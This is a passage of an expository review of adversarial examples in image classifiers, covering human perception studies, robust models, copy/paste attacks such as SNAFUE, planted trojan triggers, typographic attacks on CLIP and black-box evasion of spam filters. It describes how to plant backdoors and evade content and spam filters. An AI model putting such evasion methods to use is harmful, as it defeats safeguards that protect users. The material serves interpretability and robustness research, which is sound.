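An artefact can be useful to someone who knows its cause. The Doppler shift makes an approaching train's horn sound higher. A naive listener might think the horn itself had changed, but someone who knows the cause can calculate the train's speed from the shift.

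The Gibbs phenomenon in mathematics shows that an artefact can be both informative and misleading. If we add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. We can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but not to estimate the signal's value there.

Buckner himself raises two difficulties. The patterns could be real properties that people can't perceive, just as some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on our purpose. A film director, for example, may add lens flares deliberately.

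One way he suggests to tell artefacts from real properties is to vary the learning method and see whether the same pattern recurs. The existing evidence is mixed. Perturbations transfer between very different kinds of classifier, which suggests that the patterns come from the data. But Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels suggests that the patterns depend on the learner.

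The other test is to intervene on the pattern and see whether anything in the world changes. Buckner used to get a visual disturbance from migraine whenever he cycled through a certain forest on a sunny day. The disturbance predicted the forest perfectly, but curing it would not have changed the forest. This test could work for protein folding, where a chemist might use a pattern to produce a particular fold. It works badly for photographs, because editing a picture of a cat never changes the cat. By this standard, the ears in the picture would be an artefact, just as a faint pattern would. Buckner allows that the requirement may be too strict for some sciences.

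A more basic objection is that nobody has achieved with adversarial perturbations what premise 4 describes. Optics explains how a flare depends on the light and the lens, but no comparable theory connects a perturbation with the animal, the camera and the network. Even a theory of predictive artefacts would not cover every perturbation, because new networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned nothing true about the target class.

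### Can people guess the wrong label?

Some perturbations may be easier to read than they seem. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to certain images and asked them to guess those answers. In experiment 3b, participants instead labelled the images themselves. Each experiment had 200 online participants, except the last, which had 400.

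| Experiment | Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 abstract patterns made to fool AlexNet | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | Same patterns | One of 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | Same patterns | One of 48 labels, for "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 8 images resembling television static | The image that fits a label | 81% | 100% |
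| 5 | 100 altered handwritten digits | Any digit except the original | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with noise in one corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 106 computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

In the first experiment, people picked the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a random label can be easy to rule out. For example, a round, golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment made the task harder by using the machine's second-ranked label as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for the same blob, and most participants still preferred the top-ranked label.

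The percentages in the table show how many people did better than chance, but not how much better. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the machine about once, so two matches are already above chance. About 26% of random guessers would do that well. The observed 88% is much higher, but it could include many people who disagreed with the machine on most images. More informatively, the machine's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images in the same experiment, compared with about 10% by chance.

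Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from a prominent earlier study and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than earlier work had reported, and that it depended on which images the experimenters chose and how they designed the task. For some well-known methods of making adversarial images, people showed no agreement with the networks.

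Zhou and Firestone's images also differ from the typical adversarial example. Five of the eight experiments used patterns that never showed a recognisable object. The altered digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed, often in important places, and the noise in the corner of a photograph sometimes looked like a tiny picture of the target class. None of the experiments used a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find the gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Many such perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a screen.

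They also distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier has to pick a label from its list, so its answers can't reflect this difference, and neither could the participants' answers. The experiments therefore show that people can see some resemblance between an image and the machine's label, but not that the network relied on the same resemblance.

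### Perturbations that affect people

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations could change people's own answers. As Zhou and Firestone describe the study, people who saw an image for only 63 milliseconds and had a limited choice of labels might call an altered dog a cat. While searching for perturbations, Elsayed and colleagues accounted for human vision by passing the images through a model of the retina and blurring them in a way that reflects measurements of primate vision. The result therefore doesn't show whether perturbations made only for a network would have the same effect, or whether the effect would persist if people looked for longer.

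*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle perturbations do influence people, though an influence can be too weak to change their answer. Someone might find one photograph of an elephant slightly more clock-like than another and still see an elephant in both, while the network confidently answers "clock". If people lean in the same direction as the network, the perturbation probably contains a pattern that both respond to. But this doesn't identify the pattern or show how much of the network's error it explains.

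### Why robust models give readable perturbations

Perturbations made for adversarially trained networks are often easier to recognise. *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad, 2020) cites Tsipras and colleagues' related finding that maps of the pixels that matter most to robust networks agree well with human perception.

A small example shows how the difference can arise. Suppose a visible pattern u averages 2 in cats and −2 in dogs, with noise of standard deviation 1.41. A faint pattern v averages 0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. If the noise is bell-shaped, the most accurate classifier computes the score u + 40v and classifies an image as a cat when the score is positive. A robust model might not use v, because an attacker can easily reverse it. The table shows the shortest change that takes an average cat to each model's boundary.

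| | Ordinary model, score u + 40v | Robust model, score u |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Length of the shortest change | 0.15 | 2 |
| Visible pattern u, originally 2 | 1.996 | 0 |
| Faint pattern v, originally 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 |

An attacker can fool the ordinary model while barely changing the visible pattern. To fool the robust model, the attacker has to remove the visible cat pattern completely, and any further change in the same direction adds the dog pattern. The robust model's perturbation is readable because of its direction as well as its size. A larger attack on the ordinary model would still change mainly v, so it would look like stronger noise rather than a dog.

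The robust model's perturbation does not explain the ordinary model's output. With u = 0 and v = 0.1, the ordinary model's score is 4, so its output is still "cat". Even if u falls to −2, the average for dogs, the score is 2 and the output stays the same. Someone who looked only at the readable perturbation would wrongly conclude that the visible pattern determines the ordinary model's output, as it does the robust model's.

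Real networks don't separate the two kinds of pattern cleanly. Springer and colleagues found that perturbations made for robust networks transfer well, so the patterns in them must affect other networks too. But a network can respond to a visible pattern and still depend mostly on faint ones. The loss of accuracy on clean images suggests that adversarial training changes the decision rule. A readable perturbation is direct evidence only about the model it was made for. Even in Salvatore and colleagues' robust networks, most classes gave images that a person could not name.

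### Describing errors with named attributes

Another approach is to describe how the perturbation changes named quantities, rather than interpret the perturbation itself. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) used three image collections in which people had listed the attributes of every class. One collection, of 200 bird species, has 312 attributes, such as "red belly" and "blue head".

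Let θ(x) be the list of features that a ResNet-152 computes from image x, and φ(y) the list of attribute values for class y. The researchers trained a matrix W so that the score

θ(x)ᵀ·W·φ(y)

is highest for the correct class. The product θ(x)ᵀ·W then gives a reading for each attribute in the image. They attacked an ordinary classifier based on the same network and compared the readings before and after. In one case the network first recognised a painted bunting, with high readings for "red belly" and "blue head". After the attack it answered "herring gull", and the leading attributes were "white belly" and "white head".

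They then used an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around things it recognises, to look for these attributes in the picture. In their examples, it could usually find attributes that the two species shared, such as a long tail, but it could not find those that belonged only to the wrong species, because they weren't in the image.

The reading for "white belly" can rise even when there is no white belly in the picture. However, the detector can miss features that are present. In an example from the later paper, it drew the box for "black tail" in the wrong place.

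Using attributes lowers accuracy only slightly. The 2020 paper gives these figures for clean images and for images attacked by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01.

| Collection | Attribute classifier, clean | Ordinary classifier, clean | Ordinary classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | 93.8% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| 230 varied classes | 82.8% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 200 bird species | 76.9% | 81.0% | 31% |

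On the birds, the attack lowered the attribute classifier's accuracy by about 20 points, compared with 50 for the ordinary classifier. According to Gulshad, this is because bird species share many attributes, so several have to change before the label does. But the attack targeted the ordinary classifier, and one aimed at the attribute classifier might have lowered its accuracy more.

The readings also explain less than their names suggest. Gulshad and colleagues found that the readings for most misclassified images were closer to the wrong class's attributes than to the correct class's. That is almost guaranteed, because the attribute classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest list of attributes. The ordinary classifier uses the same features θ(x) but not W, so a high reading for "white belly" doesn't show that it used belly colour. The perturbation could have changed the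 reading and the label separately.

The 2020 paper turns the readings into counterfactual explanations. In its main example, a bird with a plain head and a black beak, instead of a crested head and a red beak, would be a pine grosbeak and not a cardinal. The paper illustrates each explanation with the real photograph from the wrong class whose attribute readings are closest to those of the attacked image. For a male mallard, the method found male red-breasted mergansers, and for a female mallard it found female mergansers, which look quite different from the males. The readings evidently keep some information about the bird's appearance as well as its species.

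People can understand the sentence about the cardinal, as Browne and Swift require, but the experiment doesn't show that it is true of the network. The perturbation only added faint noise, which changed the readings without changing how the bird looked. To test the sentence, someone would have to edit the photograph to give the cardinal a plain head and a black beak, then check whether the network classifies it as a pine grosbeak.

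## Finding wrong associations by constructing attacks

Testing whether the sentence about the cardinal is true of the network requires editing a photograph and checking how the network classifies it. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) describes a method that ends with this kind of test. A person first uses an attack to find something the network may wrongly associate with a class, then puts the suspected association into words. They test it with a copy/paste attack, which inserts one ordinary photograph into another to cause a particular misclassification.

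### Changing a picture from inside its generator

Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects, to attack a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. BigGAN builds each picture in stages, and each stage passes numbers to the next. Changing these numbers alters shapes, colours and textures instead of individual pixels, so the result is more likely to contain something a person can describe.

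In the most successful version, the generated picture becomes a square patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The search looks for the change δ to the generator's internal numbers that minimises

average over x, t and l of [ J(A(x, δ, t, l), target) + R ]

Here A(x, δ, t, l) is the source photograph x with the patch δ pasted at position l after a random distortion t, such as a rotation or a blur. J is the classifier's loss for the target class, and R penalises fine-grained patterns. The same patch has to work for many photographs, positions and distortions, so it can't depend on the details of a single image.

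The search can also reward a patch for looking realistic and for resembling a class other than the target. This did not fully disguise the target. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane but had a pufferfish's colours and patterning. These features may have become more prominent when the picture shrank to patch size.

The researchers used two controls to test whether a small picture of the target class would work as well as a generated patch. The network's average confidence in the target class was 0.24% with resized photographs of that class and 0.18% with pieces cut from the centre of such photographs. The researchers also printed the best ten of 100 disguised generated patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The average confidence in the target class was still 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

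### Bees, traffic lights and flies

One example shows the whole method:

1. The researchers chose "bee" as the source class and "fly" as the target, and generated patches that made the network label bees as flies.
2. They looked at the patches and noticed coloured circles.
3. They guessed that the network takes a bee together with colourful balls to be a fly.
4. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which has coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee.
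5. The network had labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% confidence. It labelled the new one "fly" with 97% confidence.

A person sees a bee and a traffic light in the new picture, but no fly, so the network can evidently answer "fly" when nothing in the picture looks like one. The test also addresses the concern that the generated patches might have worked through a faint pattern that people can't see, because nobody had adjusted the traffic light's pixels to fool the network.

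The association depends on the rest of the picture. Patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies. When the researchers generated images only to maximise the network's output for "fly", they found little in them that resembled a traffic light. The network also relabelled Indian elephants as African elephants when a blue object appeared in the picture, but images generated for "African elephant" alone were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

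However, these examples were selected for their success. The paper demonstrates four kinds of copy/paste attack, and for three of them the researchers tried up to ten natural images to find one that worked. They then show the six of 50 source photographs in which the pasted image most raised the classifier's confidence in the target class. If a pasted image changed the confidence by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best six of 50 photographs would still show an average rise of about 16 points. The jump in the bee example is far too large to be explained this way, but we can't tell from the selected photographs how often a traffic light has that effect.

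The guess could also be wrong in its details. A traffic light has a dark case as well as coloured circles, and it covers part of the photograph. Pasting in a plain dark box, and then other objects with coloured circles, would show which part of the guess is correct.

### Earlier ways of choosing what to paste

Copy/paste attacks are older than this method. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter and colleagues (2019) collected pictures of the visual features a network responds to. They compared the features the network assigned to one class with those it assigned to another, and the differences suggested what to paste.

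In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) fitted a description to each neuron's responses and combined it with the size of the neuron's weights. If a neuron responds to one kind of object but counts strongly towards an unrelated class, pasting that object into an image may produce the wrong label. Hernandez and colleagues used a similar method in 2022 and developed each attack for a single source image.

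Unlike a generated patch, the neuron-based methods offer a reason inside the network for the error. But they depend on describing each neuron correctly, which is difficult when features overlap. They also can't start from a chosen pair of classes and search for a way to turn one into the other. The atlas can compare two chosen classes, but unlike the patch method, it doesn't search for features that work specifically on photographs of the source class. All of these methods still required a person to interpret the results and try out images by hand.

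### Searching for natural images automatically

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the choice of image. Their method is called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. For a given source and target class, it works as follows:

1. Generate 30 patches with BigGAN that turn the source class into the target, and keep the best ten.
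2. Pass these patches and about a quarter of a million natural images through the classifier, and record the activity just before its last layer.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of a generated patch. Leave out any image for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely labels.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

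A person then only has to identify what the ten images have in common. On a ResNet-18, SNAFUE found working images for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of. In most cases, the images had features similar to those people had found by hand.

The researchers then ran two larger searches. The first paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. In the second, they tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, because a vehicle's vision system that made this mistake might fail to recognise a pedestrian.

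| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural images kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Images that worked on at least half of the source photographs | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Pairs with an image that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is weak evidence because each pair had 500 attempts, with ten images each pasted into 50 photographs. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, more than 99% of the pairs would have at least one success. The 6.9% is more informative. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces of target-class photographs, screened at the same ratio, and 10.4% of these worked on at least half of the source photographs. SNAFUE's images therefore met this standard about two-thirds as often as pieces of target photographs, even though the classifier did not rank the target among its top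 ten labels for any SNAFUE image.

Both percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the method picked the ten images using the same 50 photographs on which it measured their success. A useful second control would be to screen 300 randomly chosen images in the same way. Some of them might work by luck, so this would show how much the comparison with generated patches contributes.

Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. It also associated black and white birds with killer whales, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Casper and colleagues attribute the errors with cats and children to biases in the training photographs, and those with birds and cars to the way the network represents images. Counting the cats in the training photographs of cartons would directly test the first explanation.

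Other cases gave no clear statement to test. The images that made the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies had little in common. Those that made it mistake one breed of dog, the redbone, for another, the vizsla, shared so many features, including brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, that it was unclear which to test. For hippopotamuses and Indian elephants, the method returned pictures of African elephants, which reveal no surprising association. The method also can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of images. Generating more patches at the start made little difference, probably because most exploited the same weakness, so a search can miss other weaknesses.

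The researchers also tried replacing the person in the last step with an image-captioning program and ChatGPT. This worked for the cats and the children. For the red cars, the summary mentioned vehicles but not their colour.

### Planting faults to see whether people find them

A person studying an ordinary network has no list of its real faults to check a guess against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this by planting faults themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through ImageNet, with a few examples altered to give it 12 "trojans", which are associations between a trigger, such as a picture of a smiley, and a wrong label. The extra training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

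| Kind of trojan | How they planted it | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Gave 1 in 3,000 images a new texture and changed the label | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Changed the label of photographs that already contained the object, about 1 in 1,500 | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

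Some triggers worked on any image, such as a smiley that made the network label any image "bullfrog". Others worked only on images of a particular class. A green star, for example, produced the label "orangutan" only on images of wallets. To teach the network that restriction, the researchers also put the star on images of other classes and left their labels unchanged.

The study compared nine tools that generate or search for images likely to cause a chosen error. Seven came from earlier work, including the 2021 method for generating patches, and two were new, including SNAFUE. For each trojan, participants saw the images a tool had produced and chose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool, and another 100 saw the output of all nine, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

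No tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. If people who don't recognise the trigger guess at random, a score of 50% means that only about 43% of people recognised it. The generated patches, a variant that retrains the whole generator, SNAFUE, and one method of visualising what most activates the target's output neuron did best on average. Showing people the results of all nine tools together did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked on the style trojans, probably in part because several of them look for a small patch rather than a texture covering the whole image.

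Visualising internal neurons helped less than visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues think this is because networks usually detect a feature through several neurons acting together, and because many of the visualised neurons had little to do with the trigger.

They also tested 16 methods that mark the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. This task was easier, because the images already contained the trigger and the methods only had to mark where it was. Only one method, occlusion, consistently did better than a simple program that traces edges. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the answer changes.

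The scores may overstate how well the tools would find real faults. The correct trigger was always on the list, whereas an engineer has to think of it unaided. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, although the natural-object trojans were much weaker than the rest. The 2022 paper lists the four patch triggers among SNAFUE's candidate images, so if the benchmark used the same collection, the search could return the trigger itself. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, which matter to an engineer who has to check every suggestion.

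*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entries to a later public competition set a new record on the benchmark, but that helping people to diagnose trojans reliably remains difficult. The third-place method, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), takes concepts that a language model supplies in words and uses CLIP to relate them to the classifier. Its developers used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans. Four is a small number, but identifying secret trojans is closer to real debugging than choosing from eight options.

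### Written words that override the picture

CLIP wrongly treats the written name of an object as evidence that the object is present. Anyone can test this without an image generator. Writing "orange" on a photograph of something else, which is called a typographic attack, can make CLIP classify it as an orange. CLIP presumably learned this association because words in a picture often appear in its caption too.

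In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 29 words on OpenCLIP, an open version of the model. They placed one large word on each photograph without completely hiding the main object. The strength of the association depended heavily on the word. "Orange" became the model's first choice for 56.5% of the photographs and "church" for 48.5%, but "cat" for only 6.1% and "projectile" for none. The average over all 29 words was about 22%.

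The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce the effect. They treated the network as a graph in which each connection passes the output of one component to a later one. To test each connection in turn, they ran the model on a photograph with a word and replaced the value passed along that connection with its value for the same photograph without the word. If the output for the written class hardly changed, they removed the connection. The remaining connections form a circuit.

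To weaken the attack, they estimated a direction v for each component in the circuit, the average difference between its activity with and without the word. They then changed the component's activity h to

h − α · max(0, h·v/‖v‖²) · v

where α sets the strength. For example, if v = (1, 0), h = (3, 2) and α = 1, the result is (0, 2), so the part that points in the direction of the word disappears. If h = (−3, 2), nothing changes.

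The next table gives averages over 13 words that worked in attacks, with circuits found for three ways of placing the text. Each cell shows the value before and after the intervention.

| Text used to find the circuit | Attack success | Accuracy on photographs with text | Accuracy on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
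| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose α to reduce attack success by about 90%, so the size of that reduction is not itself a finding. More importantly, the model recovered much of its accuracy on photographs with text, and for two of the three circuits it lost little accuracy on clean photographs. Intervening on the same number of connections outside the circuit did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than most attempts to trace an error through the layers provide, because changing the activity changed the answer.

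The figures for small and border text are harder to interpret. Attack success before the intervention is almost the same in all three rows, but in the word-by-word test it depended heavily on placement. In that test, "espresso" succeeded 47% of the time as one large word, 77% as many small words and 80% along the border. In the later comparison, its success rate before the intervention is about 46% for all three placements. The researchers may have tested all three circuits on photographs with one large word. If so, the table doesn't show how well the method defends against the other two placements.

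Other circuits could probably explain the attack too. When Żukowska and colleagues searched repeatedly for the circuit behind an ordinary class, using different photographs each time, the circuits they found shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They take this to mean that the network has several overlapping ways of computing the same answer.

### Rare combinations and faint perturbations

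A successful copy/paste attack shows that a fault exists, but the harm it does in ordinary use depends on how often the two objects appear together. Suppose adding a cat changes the label of half of all photographs of envelopes, and one in 10,000 such photographs contains a cat. The fault then causes one error in 20,000 photographs of envelopes, and repairing it would hardly change the network's accuracy. Estimating the harm for a real system would require counting how often the objects appear together in the photographs it receives, which SNAFUE's success rates do not measure.

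The rarity of a combination matters less when an attacker is trying to cause the error, because the attacker can create the combination deliberately. Casper et al. (2021) mention that people have inserted other images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic filters.

It is less clear what we can learn from visible patches about the invisible perturbations discussed so far. SNAFUE's images completely replace about 15% of a photograph, while a standard attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. A network could confuse bees and traffic lights with flies for one reason and respond to faint noise for another. The bee example shows that coloured circles can push the answer towards "fly", but not that a faint perturbation with the same result contains anything like them.

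For five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, the researchers trained the network on a mixture of clean images and images altered through the generator. Its accuracy at telling the two classes apart in such mixtures rose by an average of 42 percentage points, so adversarial training can reduce this weakness. If the same training also protected the network against faint perturbations, or if training against faint perturbations made copy/paste attacks fail, the two kinds of error would probably share a cause.

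## Measuring decision boundaries with many adversarial examples

A copy/paste attack tests one suspected association, but researchers can also use adversarial examples to measure a classifier's decision boundary. The smallest perturbation that changes an input's predicted class shows how far away the boundary is and in which direction. Many of these perturbations together begin to show the boundary's shape.

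For a linear rule with the score f(x) = w·x + b, one measurement is enough. The smallest L2 perturbation that takes x to the boundary is

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so δ is (−2.4, −3.2). Adding δ to x gives (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. Because δ is perpendicular to the boundary, its components have the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4. The boundary passes through (0.6, 0.8), so it is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, and the label of x shows which class is on each side. This determines w and b up to a positive scale factor, which doesn't affect how the classifier labels any point.

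This works only with the smallest perturbation. The point (3, −2) also lies on the other side, but countless lines separate it from (3, 4).

### Learning a rule from its answers

A black-box attacker can learn about a classifier only from its outputs. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examines how much such an attacker needs to learn. The attacker starts with one message that a spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message to see whether it is blocked. Each change to the ideal spam message carries a penalty, and the attacker tries to find the message with the lowest total penalty that gets through. The number of queries must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the attacker doesn't have to learn the whole decision boundary.

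For linear rules with continuous inputs, the attacker can learn the rule to any chosen precision anyway. Applied to the rule above, with (3, 4) as the positive input and (0, 0) as the negative one, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Change the values of the positive input to those of the negative one, one at a time. The answer is still positive at (0, 4) and turns negative at (0, 0), so x₂ has a positive weight. Call this weight 1.
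2. Search between those two points for the place where the answer switches, which is (0, 1.25).
3. Lower x₂ by 1, to (0, 0.25). The score is now 1 below the switching point.
4. Raise x₁ until the answer switches again, at about 1.33. The weight of x₁ is therefore 1/1.33, or 0.75.

The weights 0.75 and 1 have the correct ratio. Each query halves the interval being searched, so extra precision takes few additional queries. If evasions are compared by the total size of their changes, the smallest one changes only the value with the largest weight. Here it lowers x₂ by 5, whereas the changes in the smallest L2 perturbation add up to 5.6.

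A word is either present in a message or absent, so it can't be adjusted gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that for such inputs, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect a linear filter's answer is NP-complete. Suppose four words have weights of 6, 10, 15 and 0.5, and the filter blocks a message if its total exceeds 20. The fourth word never matters, because no combination of the others is close enough to 20 for an extra 0.5 to push it over the limit. If the limit is 21, the fourth word matters in a message that also contains the words with weights 6 and 15. Finding such a combination can require an enormous search when there are many words.

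Evading the filter is still feasible. If all changes count equally, the attacker can start from the legitimate message and treat it as a heavily changed version of the spam message. The attacker then undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with a different one, as long as the message still gets through. When neither step is possible, the attacker has an adversarial example with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and hasn't had to learn which of the other words matter.

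Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, while the attacker knew at most 23,000 English words. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the message did not change the filter's classification. In the remaining runs, the median number of changes was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the word list, and no run needed more than 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000.

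However, evading a classifier is sometimes as hard as searching through every possible message. If a rule lets through only two messages and the attacker knows the less useful one, the attacker can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

### Local pieces of a deep network's boundary

A deep network's boundary is curved, so a single measurement describes it only near one image. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. From the point (2, 0), the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary ends at (1, 0) and is perpendicular to the circle there. Someone who assumed the boundary was linear would conclude that it is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and would wrongly assign (0, 3) to the class inside the circle.

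*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews what researchers have learned about these local pieces of the boundary. Two-dimensional slices through the same image can show a boundary that is nearly flat, strongly curved or far away, depending on the directions of the slice. Comparing many images shows that the directions perpendicular to the boundary are strongly correlated from image to image and together span only a small part of the input space. These directions also line up between networks. The review offers this as an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, but it leaves open what aligned the directions. All these measurements are approximate, because an attack gives only an upper limit on an image's distance from the boundary.

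### Comparing margins in chosen directions

The same research group turned this into a systematic method. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, allow the perturbation to use only a chosen set of directions, called a subspace, and measure the smallest change within it that alters the answer. For a linear rule this margin is

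|f(x)| / ‖w_S‖

where w_S is the part of w that lies in the subspace S. For the rule with w = (3, 4), the point (3, 4) has these margins.

| Permitted directions | Length of w_S | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 4 |
| x₂ only | 4 | 5 |
| x₁ only | 3 | 6.67 |
| Parallel to the boundary | 0 | None, as the answer never changes |

A short margin marks a direction that the rule uses, and a long one marks a direction that it ignores.

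Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which the right answer is known. One of the data's 100 directions separates the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contain only random noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 examples, and a logistic regression for comparison. The table gives the median margins.

| Permitted directions | Deep network | Logistic regression |
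|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions out of all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

(The paper's formula places the classes at +5 and −5, which would put the midpoint 5 away from each. The measured 2.5 suggests that they were really 5 apart in total, but this doesn't affect the comparison between directions.)

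As expected, the margin is smallest in the informative direction. The last row shows how easily the method can fail. Random directions overlap slightly with the informative one, so a researcher who measured only in random subspaces would find similar margins everywhere and couldn't tell which directions the network uses. The method works only if the chosen directions at least roughly match the features, which nobody knows in advance for photographs.

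"Ignores" is also a matter of degree. The deep network's margin in the noise directions is only five times its margin in the informative one. A finite training set always leaves some accidental correlation between noise and labels, and the classifier picks it up. For a simple linear classifier trained on N examples, the weight in S noise directions, relative to the useful weight, is typically about

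σ·√S / (ε·√N)

where σ is the size of the noise and ε the size of the useful signal. Four times as many examples would only halve it.

### Which image frequencies a network uses

For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. They measured margins in each frequency band. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly even, which suggests that those networks use fine detail as well as broad shapes.

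The architecture, rather than the data, could have caused this pattern. To check, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins also reversed, though not exactly. The margins therefore depend strongly on which frequencies in the data hold useful information.

They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, keeping a quarter of the wave patterns. A network trained on the filtered images had long margins at high frequencies and still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. The ordinary network got only 27.5% of the filtered images right. Removing the fine detail therefore changed its answers, which supports the interpretation of its short margins. The size of the effect depends on the architecture,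 since an ordinary network of a different design classified 61.4% of the filtered images correctly.

A long margin in a direction shows that the network does not use that direction, but the direction may still help to classify the images. For example, ordinary MNIST networks have long margins at high frequencies, but a new network trained on MNIST with the low frequencies removed still reached 98.7% accuracy on the filtered images.

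Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help tell the classes apart. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which leftover starting weights make a network sensitive in directions that the training data never use. The filtered CIFAR-10 images left many directions unused, and the network was insensitive to changes along those directions. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the network with a penalty on large weights, one of the two remedies that Melamed and colleagues proposed for this sensitivity, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would be a better test.

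### Searching for blind spots in software settings

Adversarial examples can also help find where a classifier needs correcting. *Towards Adversarial Configurations for Software Product Lines* (Temple, Acher and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for programs with too many combinations of settings to test them all. Its example is MOTIV, an industrial program that generates artificial videos for testing computer vision. MOTIV has more than 100 settings and roughly 10³¹⁴ possible configurations, and it takes about half an hour to produce one video. Some videos are too dark or noisy to use.

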